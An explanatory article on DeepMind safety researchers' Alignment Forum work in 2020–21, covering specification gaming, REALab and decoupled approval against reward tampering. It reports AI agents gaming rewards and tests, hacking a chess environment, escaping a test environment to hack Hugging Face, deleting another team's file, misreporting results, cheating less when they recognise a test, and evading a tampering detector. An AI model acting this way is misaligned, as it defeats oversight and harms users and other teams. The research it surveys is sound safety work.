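# DeepMind safety researchers on the Alignment Forum, 2020 to 2021

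## The team, the forum and the Alignment Newsletter

The Alignment Forum is a public website where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want them to do. In 2020 and 2021, safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, shared essays and papers there and answered critics. An AI system learns from some statement or signal of its objective, and much of their writing was about how that signal can be wrong or how the system can come to interfere with it.

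The people who run LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site, launched the forum in 2018. In their 2021 guide to the forum, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, they counted several hundred contributors, about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. Anyone could read the forum, but only some 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review. Members could also promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally did not guarantee membership, because the organisers first wanted several existing members to be excited about a person's work. Everyone else could comment on LessWrong, where all forum posts also appear, and from August 2021 could submit posts for review.

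The organisers hoped that fast publication and readers' votes would serve a young field as journals and conferences serve older ones, and they likened the voting to peer review. But DeepMind researchers could post without an editor's approval and did not have to answer objections. Their work had an audience on the forum from the start. In 2018 the organisers asked 34 early users what they wanted to read. Machine-learning research of the kind that OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams produce scored 4.2 out of 5, just behind more theoretical research at 4.4.

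### The team and its routes to the forum

In September 2018, Victoria Krakovna, who posts on the forum as Vika, announced the safety team's new blog on Medium in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The blog's first essay, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical safety into specification (stating the right objective), robustness (keeping a system safe when conditions change) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in operation). The team's later work on gaming, tampering and incentives falls mainly under specification.

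The researchers had different agendas. By May 2022, when DeepMind's Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving advertised jobs on the forum, the group had two teams. The Alignment Team ran many small projects, while the Scalable Alignment Team tried a few approaches on the largest models available. Shah and Irving described the Alignment Team as a collection of people who would not normally be expected to work together. Krakovna estimated that the two teams together had about 20 to 25 full-time staff that year.

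Their writing reached the forum by several routes. *Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, appeared on DeepMind's company blog on 21 April 2020 and on the forum on 6 May. For pieces on Medium, Krakovna had usually posted a short entry with a link. Researchers put papers on the preprint server arXiv first, and might then post a summary on the forum or ask readers there for comments. Staff also posted essays under their own names, which could draw more discussion than company material. On Krakovna's list of posts, two such essays from mid-2020 have 36 and 24 comments, while the specification gaming essay has 9, but their subjects differ too much for the counts to show whether the format mattered.

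The same few names recur across the team's papers. Krakovna, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is the first author of the specification gaming essay. Ramana Kumar led the team's 2020 tampering paper on REALab, a test platform, and Jonathan Uesato led the one on decoupled approval, a training method. Richard Ngo, a research engineer, worked on both papers. Kumar and Uesato also co-wrote the specification gaming essay, as did Zachary Kenton, who led a 2021 paper on language models. Tom Everitt studied incentives with causal diagrams. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, he and FHI researcher Ryan Carey founded a working group on the subject in late 2020. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is listed last on the essay and also worked on the tampering and causal papers. Because these papers share so many authors, agreement between them is weak evidence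 that separate groups had reached the same view.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of this work describes AI systems using the terms of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For example, a robot starts on square 1 of a three-square corridor, and a dry plant stands on square 3. At each step the robot can move left, move right or pour water, and a watered plant stays watered.

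The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, which here means the robot's square and whether the plant is dry. The *reward function* assigns a number to what the agent does. Suppose the designer gives 1 when the robot waters the dry plant and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go right until square 3, then pour". Together, the states, actions, transitions between states and rewards make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model of RL. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

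Researchers often discount later rewards, so that the agent gains by finishing sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9 the robot's total is

r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.9² r₂ + 0.9³ r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on. Going right twice and then pouring earns 0.9² = 0.81, and no policy does better. Now suppose the designer, with the same wish in mind, writes a reward of 1 for every pour on square 3. The best policy is then to walk to the plant and pour for ever. Its total is 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which comes to 8.1, and the plant drowns. The learning algorithm has done its job perfectly. The designer's rule was wrong.

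In a textbook Markov decision process, no action can change the reward function. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a real reward function has to exist somewhere physical, on a computer or in a person's head, where an agent's actions might affect it.

### The order of events

Shah came to DeepMind from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where he had started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research. CHAI announced on 15 July 2020 that he would join DeepMind after his PhD. That October, he wrote in issue 122 of the newsletter that he had "just started" there. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021), posted at New Year, listed him as a research scientist on the technical artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team.

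| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2020 | Krakovna and colleagues publish *Specification gaming* on DeepMind's blog |
| 6 May 2020 | The essay appears on the Alignment Forum |
| June 2020 | Jan Leike, one of its authors, leaves DeepMind |
| 15 July 2020 | CHAI announces Shah's move |
| October 2020 | Shah starts at DeepMind |
| November 2020 | Kumar, Uesato and colleagues release the REALab and decoupled approval papers |
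| Late 2020 | Everitt and Carey found the causal incentives working group |
| March 2021 | Kenton and colleagues release their paper on language agents |
| April 2021 | Shah reviews three years of the newsletter |
| October 2021 | Krakovna and a co-author post on optimisation in the Game of Life |

Shah therefore did not work on the specification gaming essay as a DeepMind employee. By the time the tampering papers came out, he was reviewing his colleagues' work.

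Other forum writing from these two years was less closely tied to DeepMind. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) sets out in roughly 15,000 words why AGI might threaten human existence. He wrote that the report had come to represent his own views more than anyone else's. It was circulating by October 2020, but he had left DeepMind in September, according to his profile on The Org, a company directory, so the report is at most a borderline case of DeepMind writing. By March 2022 he was working at OpenAI, as Filan (2022) noted when introducing him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. *Alignment of Language Agents*, by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, appeared as a preprint on 26 March 2021, and forum readers could find it in issue 144 of Shah's newsletter. Krakovna posted on what the coronavirus pandemic might teach about a slow rise of advanced AI (31 May 2020) and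 on how to choose a baseline when measuring an agent's side effects (4 July 2020). *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, on a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, followed on 16 October 2021.

### The Alignment Newsletter

Shah sent out the first issue on 9 April 2018, to himself and one test recipient. He wanted to tell technical researchers what they should be reading. A year later he had 889 subscribers, far more than the 100 to 200 he would have expected if most safety researchers had signed up. For a time he had a good deal of help: according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), eight people were actively writing summaries, with the option of pay, and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher.

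Subscribers received each issue by email, and Shah also posted it on the forum. Each entry had a summary and often an opinion, both under the writer's name, and a public spreadsheet listed all the summaries. Shah considered the opinions the key feature. He reasoned that researchers write up ideas they already think are important, so their accounts lean positive, and that someone who did not do the work can better judge how much the result matters. He worried that his own posts did not get this kind of outside assessment.

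His entry on a paper by Krakovna and colleagues about side effects, in issue 122, is typical. Designers cannot list everything that an agent should leave undisturbed. In the paper, the agent therefore expects to be given a new, randomly chosen task later, which gives it a reason to keep its options open. Shah explained that this alone would backfire. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent gains by stopping them, because eating the food removes an option for good. To prevent this, the agent earns the extra reward only for future tasks that would still have been possible under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Since the person would have eaten the food anyway, interfering brings no gain, at least where events are deterministic. In a one-sentence opinion, Shah said he liked the more principled basis and found it encouraging that the results resembled those of earlier methods.

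Shah published that mild approval of his new colleagues' paper in the issue in which he announced his new job. He wrote that readers who had taken his summaries of CHAI's work with a grain of salt should now do the same for DeepMind's. He said he tried not to favour his employer, "but who knows how well I succeed at that." By issue 130 he was also printing a notice that the newsletter gave his personal views and not those of his employer, though the notice did not address possible partiality towards colleagues, as his earlier warning had.

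When Shah looked back over three years of the newsletter in April 2021, it had 2,443 subscribers. About 39% of them opened a typical issue, down from just over 50% two years before, and the share who clicked through to a source had fallen from 10–15% to 4%. He was not much concerned, because the number of people opening an issue had risen from about 450 to about 950, and he suspected that fuller summaries left readers with less need to click.

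Many of his early summaries were what he called advertisements, which gave a problem and a result so that readers could decide whether to open the paper. He had since moved towards explanations, which gave the key insight so that readers did not need to read the paper, and he sometimes gave a whole issue to one subject. He covered fewer items per issue, although the field was producing more. His views on alignment had settled, and he now chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding. Nine other people could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped and the rest wrote only occasionally, so he chose most of the articles himself.

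Shah told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He picked entries for what other alignment researchers would benefit from knowing, not for how useful the work was to the world, so steady progress on a known problem might matter a great deal and still be left out. The newsletter is therefore good evidence of what one well-placed researcher thought his peers should know, but it is poor evidence of what they were doing, and a paper's absence from it means little. Shah called another writer's annual literature review a "stark demonstration" of how much he left out, and in 2019 he had admitted to skipping good work on the mathematical foundations of agency because he found it hard to understand.

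He also wrote that when a paper left him lukewarm, his opinion of it almost always rose after he talked to the authors. At DeepMind, he could talk to colleagues about their papers far more easily than to most outside authors, so the newsletter may have covered DeepMind work more favorably without any loyalty on his part. The more favorable coverage was not necessarily a mistake, since he may simply have understood those papers better. Readers seldom pushed back. In the first year, he received a comment on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks.

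The newsletter stopped appearing weekly in 2022. In the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio edition that Robert Miles recorded, issue 171 came out on 23 January and issue 172 on 5 July. Shah apologised for the gap, saying he had been busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He said he meant to resume but did not promise a weekly schedule. Issue 173, about DeepMind's recent language models, came out as a podcast on 21 July and is the last in the series.

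## Specification gaming: the post and the list of examples

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An invented example is a robot that drowns a plant because it earns a reward for every pour. Real examples had appeared in papers and blog posts for decades. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) gathered 30 of them in a public spreadsheet. She announced it on her blog on 2 April 2018 and reposted the announcement on LessWrong, with a form that let anyone submit more.

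Much of the material came from earlier collections by the writer Gwern Branwen, the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and Joel Lehman and colleagues, who had compiled stories about evolutionary algorithms. Krakovna put the entries into a common format and selected for clear hacks, leaving out solutions that were only surprising or poor. When the list reached 50 entries, she estimated she had spent about ten hours on it, and its popularity surprised her. By April 2020 it had about 60. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an outside copy from April 2024, has at most 72 and credits Shah, Leike and Kumar with some of them. Forum users were still linking to *Specification gaming examples in AI* in July 2026.

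The essay that Krakovna wrote with eight colleagues drew on this list. Fox (2020) posted a bare link to it on the forum, titled *DeepMind team on specification gaming*, two days after it appeared on DeepMind's blog. Krakovna posted the full text on 6 May at the suggestion of Oliver Habryka, a moderator, who expected people to want a standard piece on the subject that they could link to.

### Two views of a loophole

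Krakovna and colleagues wanted to reach RL researchers, many of whom had no reason to see specification gaming as a problem. When a researcher uses Atari games to test whether a learning algorithm can find a way to a high score, the algorithm has done well if the agent finds a loophole. For someone who wants a robot to stack blocks, finding a loophole is a failure. The fault in that case lies in the task specification, which includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward function.

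An inventive solution can also be what the designer wanted. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move, which proved pivotal. The real goal was to win at Go, so the surprise was welcome. Krakovna and colleagues placed such solutions on a single spectrum with undesirable ones and conceded that they had no objective way to distinguish the two.

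They also argued that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. Suppose a reward function has a loophole that takes a long and unlikely sequence of actions to reach. A weak algorithm never finds it and settles on something close to the intended behaviour, so the designer sees nothing wrong. A stronger algorithm trained on the same reward finds the loophole. The weak agent's good behaviour was therefore poor evidence that the reward was right.

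### How specifications go wrong

One source of error is reward shaping, in which the designer adds small rewards along the way because the final one is too rare to learn from. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the agent to finish quickly and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

Krakovna and colleagues noted that shaping can change the best policy if it is not "potential-based", a term they left unexplained, and a forum reader asked for a sentence or two on it. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure progress along the track. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

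F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 1 and three points on the track, A, B and C, with potentials 0, 10 and 20. Going from A to B earns 10, and so does going from B to C. Returning from C to A costs 20, so the lap earns nothing, and the same holds for any closed loop.

Now suppose there is a green block at each of the three points, and every hit earns a fixed reward of 10. A boat that hits each block once and then finishes, which earns another 100, collects 130. A boat that circles five times collects 150 and can keep going.

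With γ below 1, the potentials cancel in a similar way. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two Φ(s₁) terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded and the run never ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so the shaping cannot make a worse policy score higher than a better one.

The list includes an older case of the same mistake. In 1998 two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. Their reward lacked the subtraction in the formula, so the cyclist was not penalised for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

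A designer can also describe the final outcome incompletely. In a 2017 experiment, a robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It earned reward when the bottom face of the red block was high enough, so it turned the block over instead. The essay gave the impression that more height meant more reward, and a forum reader asked why the arm had not put the upturned block on top of the blue one. Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed amount for grasping the block with its bottom face above 3 cm, so stacking it upside down would have been harder and earned no more. A better specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

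People often find it easier to recognise a good result than to define one, so designers can instead train a *reward model*, a program that predicts human judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. But the judgements can be wrong. In a grasping task, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it was holding the object. The reward model can also generalise badly from sound judgements. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, one such model rewarded a movement that looked like the start of grabbing a key, and the agent learned to make the movement without taking the key. Further feedback can correct such errors if the person giving it can see what the agent is doing.

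Other specifications rest on false assumptions about the world. A simulated robot that was meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the physics simulator. Krakovna and colleagues argued that such cases are also relevant outside simulators. The robot's designer had assumed that the simulated physics worked, and the designer of a real traffic system might similarly assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

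The last cause they discussed was tampering, where the agent interferes with whatever represents its objective. A traffic system that earns reward for satisfied users could nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach instead of giving them good directions. Krakovna had remarked while reviewing her list that it contained no real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because the agents of the time had too few actions available.

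### The forum's response

Krakovna had received little feedback on the essay and asked for some at TAISU, an AI safety unconference. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the content was "mostly stuff that was already obvious" for most LessWrong readers, though he thought it would be excellent for undergraduates new to the subject. Krakovna agreed that it contained no new concepts. She and her co-authors had written it as an introduction for machine-learning researchers, especially those working on reinforcement learning.

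Wentworth also questioned how the essay divided the problem into three challenges: capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions, and avoiding tampering. He asked why designers who could manage the first would need to worry about the others. Krakovna replied that the first is about designing the specification and the other two are about implementing it. Even a perfectly designed reward function can fail if the agent can alter it or if the designer has misunderstood the environment.

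Krakovna's distinction answers the question, but it does not sort the cases neatly. In her earlier review of the list, she had classed an agent's use of a bug in Q*bert to gain nearly a million points as tampering, but the essay treats simulator bugs and tampering as separate problems. She told Wentworth that the breakdown was not meant to be principled.

Koen Holtman, another safety researcher, objected to a diagram in the essay that labelled gaming as valid within the design of RL algorithms. He wrote that algorithm designers, who were among the intended readers, could conclude from it that their field had nothing to contribute to alignment. The discussion at TAISU produced one piece of advice for them, which was to talk to safety researchers before deploying an RL system in the real world. Krakovna added that they should know that the wider problem exists and that advanced agents will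 need general solutions. She said that anyone in a position to deploy such an agent should look for those solutions instead of patching each loophole.

Holtman had a point, since most of the essay describes a problem for RL researchers to be aware of without giving them something to work on. But it also raises a partly algorithmic question that they could work on, which is whether an agent could be built to correct its designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them.

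### Examples as evidence

Krakovna valued the list because it was useful in arguments. People who hear of one loophole tend to reply that the designer should just close it. That reply is much less convincing after 50 loopholes, many of them obvious only in hindsight. The list supports this point by showing that gaming happens with evolutionary algorithms, game-playing agents and physical robots, and that the tricks have little in common. One program for repairing software, which had to match its output to a file of correct answers, deleted the file and output nothing.

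The list cannot show how often gaming happens, so its 60 examples do not establish the essay's claim that these behaviours are "common". Nobody submits the training runs in which an agent did as intended, so there is no total to compare the examples with. Contributors also send in what amuses them, and Krakovna thought the fun of reading about cheating machines was part of the list's appeal. The number of submissions also depends on how many people are reading the list. A commenter in the forum thread *Specification gaming examples in AI* reported a batch of new ones after the list had attracted attention.

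Later work addressed this weakness with a formal definition and controlled tests. In 2022 theorists published the definition, using the now more common name "reward hacking". A stand-in for the true reward is hackable if some change of policy can raise the expected stand-in reward while lowering the expected true reward. Applying the definition requires someone to write down the true reward, which designers find hard to do. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observed that most known cases had been discovered after the fact, in leading commercial systems that are impractical to study under controlled conditions. They made a text version, for language models, of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that DeepMind had released in 2017.

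### Gaming by language models

In 2025 researchers at Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often hacked the game unprompted. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them normal play would not work. Using the study's revised figures, Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs.

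Language models usually have a good idea of what their designers want, unlike the boat in Coast Runners, which had no information beyond the points. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the testing organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, even though they showed that they knew users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. This bears on Wentworth's question because it shows that a model can have a fair grasp of the human concept of a task and still pursue the score.

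The security hole imagined in the essay also has a real counterpart now. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Tests with a fixed number of runs do give rates, but the rates vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two of Anthropic's Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The security firm Gray Swan tested newer models in 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up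 space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using.

The same model can have different rates on different tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 30% for Opus 5.5 and 10% for Fable 5.2 on another benchmark, which is still in development. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor. These results are quick and tentative, but if they hold, a model may score low partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

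Detecting specification gaming is also difficult. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching hacks in programming tasks and found that a language model judge worked very well in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little. In a less clear case, peralice at first took some flagged runs for mistakes by the grader, then found that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code.

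Hacking can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code that targeted particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and included 20,111 agents.

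Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated after Vaid removed it from theirs.

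Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, which would explain the effect of the labels, and that a cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected ones.

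Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% where planted honest agents posted warnings. In small teams, a warning had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated.

The cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, against 32% for the comparison group. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. About four-fifths of all the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted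 cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that spread in a similar way among agents proving theorems. One agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, and others picked up the fraudulent proofs from a shared library.

The 2020 definition assumes that a task has one literal specification. Vaid's agents had two, a written rule and an automatic check, and the agents that cheated broke the rule to pass the check. Training on such checks may have wider effects. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that models trained on mild hacks later committed hacks that required serious harm. Uesato, who co-wrote the essay, also co-wrote a November 2025 paper linking reward hacking in the training of production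 models to broader misalignment. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that they circulate warnings before accepting anything.

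## REALab and decoupled approval: agents that can alter their own feedback

A few weeks before their two papers on tampering came out on 17 November 2020, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues posted drafts on the forum and asked for comments. Tampering is when an agent interferes with whatever represents or communicates its objective. The researchers hoped to clarify the concept, and in particular to show why the remark "but the agent maximized its given reward function" is usually based on the wrong framing.

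The remark makes sense if the reward is the goal by definition. In that case, an agent that gives itself a very high score by rewriting the file that holds it has done what its designer asked. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead treated the score as information about the goal. Altering the score then does not change the task, which the agent may be doing badly.

### Evaluation and feedback

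Their main example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant might get the user addicted to games, which would make the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy. The ratings would then rise, although the user might never have agreed to this at the start. Standard RL cannot describe what went wrong, because it makes the *secure feedback assumption* that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward.

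Standard RL also uses the reward to evaluate the agent and to teach it. Kumar and colleagues separated these roles. The true reward defines the task, and the agent cannot influence it. For the assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction, judged by the preferences they had before any manipulation. The feedback is whatever the agent's designer chooses to teach with, such as ratings or demonstrations, and it has to pass through the world the agent acts in.

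They still assumed that the feedback is accurate when the supervisor gives it. That assumption excludes badly designed rewards like the one in Coast Runners. Krakovna drew a similar distinction for Wentworth between designing a specification and implementing it.

A *corrupt feedback MDP* expresses this mathematically. In state S the agent takes an action and also submits a query K. The supervisor's true feedback is D = δ(S, K), where δ is the feedback function that the agent's designer has chosen. The world then moves to a new state S′, and the agent observes

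D̃ = c(S′, K, D)

where c is the corruption function. If nothing has interfered with the feedback, D̃ equals D. The action does not appear in the formula, but it helps determine S′, which is how the agent can corrupt what it observes. In standard RL the query is always the action just taken. Here the agent can also ask about an action that it does not take.

### Feedback stored in blocks

REALab is a simulated 3D world in which an agent moves around and collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, with no separate reward channel, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Each new value changes the position of one block, the offset block, relative to the original position of the other, the base block. Moving the offset block corrupts one reading, while moving the base block also corrupts all later ones. Tampering follows from the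 simulated physics, so nobody had to program it as a special move.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

An agent that learned from rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. This raised its observed reward far more than any apple could. An agent that learned from demonstrations gathered apples and left the blocks alone, though it scored somewhat lower than the demonstrator. In theory it could have fixed the blocks in place to make the demonstrations easier to copy, but it did not.

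The third agent received value advice, which rates each action with its later consequences taken into account. It maximised the rating of each step separately, so it had no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. It gathered apples as intended until its route took it next to a block, then picked the block up and carried it.

Kumar and colleagues offered REALab as a unit test. If an algorithm tampers there, designers should be very wary of using it in the real world, but passing the test proves much less. The agent can solve the tasks while ignoring the blocks, whereas a personal assistant has to interact with its user. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers adjusted the distance. The tampering rates they measured therefore depend partly on where they put the blocks.

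### How decoupled approval works

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues looked for a training method that would remove the incentive to tamper. They used approval feedback, in which a supervisor rates how desirable an action is overall, including its long-term consequences. Because the supervisor has already considered the future, the agent can be myopic and maximise only the approval of its current step. In an ordinary RL algorithm, this means setting the discount factor to zero.

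Myopia alone does not stop the value-advice agent from tampering when it can do so in a single step. One solution would be for the agent to propose each action and wait for a rating before acting. The action could not then affect its own rating, but a person would have to be present at every step.

Decoupled approval aims for the same benefit without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It executes one and asks the supervisor for feedback on the other, called the query. The algorithm updates the policy using only that feedback. If the executed action corrupts the feedback, the corruption is no more likely to favour a query about tampering than any other query.

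Suppose an agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to any feedback the agent sees. In standard training, the agent sees 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent chooses the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, with a 50% chance of each option. It tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to the feedback for both. The agent sees an average of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working ranks higher by the correct difference of 1.

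The proof for policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, generalises this example. After a query k in state s, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)

where π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k, ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and c is now just the offset in the state that follows. Since the query and the executed action are independent, the average contribution of the offset is the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1 and raising some lowers others. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without corruption.

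In the example, let θ be the log-odds of working. At 50/50 the derivative is +0.5 for a query about working and −0.5 for a query about tampering. The expected update is 0.5 × 6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as with uncorrupted feedback. Standard training gives −2.25, which pushes the agent towards tampering. With decoupled approval, a single update can still push the agent that way. For example, the update is −5 when the agent tampers and also asks about tampering. Only the average over many steps matches the update from uncorrupted feedback.

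The method also works with Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, if it corrects for how often the agent asks about each action. Without this correction, the algorithm can settle on tampering even though the query and action are still independent.

### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. They averaged the results over two training runs with different random seeds.

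| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable baseline for accidental disturbance. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate. Much of the improvement over standard RL came with the switch to myopic approval, and decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. Decoupling's effect on returns is less clear, because the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is small given only two runs and returns that could vary by up to 1 between seeds.

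Penalising detected tampering did not solve the problem, because the agent learned to get around the detector.

### What the method assumes

The proof covers only corruption that adds the same amount to the feedback regardless of the query. Uesato and colleagues thought this assumption was too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they called self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback on queries about themselves, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is a good thing.

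In the example, suppose that tampering adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering. If the agent chooses each action half the time, it now sees 1 for working and an average of 5 for tampering, so tampering scores higher. If it tampers only 5% of the time, the average for tampering is 0.5 and working still scores higher. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a weaker guarantee might hold while such actions remain rare enough, but they did not prove it. REALab tested the assumption only to a limited extent, because an agent cannot use the blocks to raise feedback permanently for particular actions only.

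The experiments also used an unusually well-informed supervisor, a neural network that had already learned the task with access to the true rewards. It rated each action by comparing the action's estimated value with the average for all available actions. It didn't penalize tampering as such, which makes the low tampering rates more impressive. But a human supervisor may not be able to judge as well where each action would lead. Decoupling makes this harder, because the human has to imagine the results of an action that the agent never takes.

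Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. Uesato and colleagues pointed to earlier approval-based systems that had learned simple games from under 15 minutes of human feedback. They also suggested asking people about larger actions, such as where a robot should go, instead of individual motor commands. Larger actions are easier to judge, but a single one may contain a whole sequence of tampering, which makes myopia less protective and decoupling more important.

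### Shah's opinion and the forum's

Shah reviewed the method in the Alignment Newsletter soon after joining DeepMind. He liked that it explicitly relied on a supervisor who can give good feedback about tampering when the agent asks about it without having done it. Earlier work, including proposals for agents that judge plans by their current reward function, had not made clear to him where that information would come from. He thought the method required little of the supervisor. If an assistant asks about rewriting the file that holds its ratings, the user only has to see that this would not help it be a good assistant, even if they don't recognise it as tampering.

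Shah's main reservation was that REALab resets after every episode, which undoes any damage. Decoupled approval avoids reinforcing tampering, but an agent that learns by trial and error still has to try it first. This is acceptable when each act does little harm, but not when a single act permanently replaces the reward function. Shah thought the method might help more with future systems that reason about what to do, because they might never try tampering if they had no incentive to. Both papers thank him for extensive discussions, so he knew the work well and was not an outside reviewer.

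A commenter on the forum post found the idea very interesting but was "somewhat nervous about reliance on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is." This concern applies most directly to the proof, which depends on the researchers' description of how feedback can go wrong.

### MONA

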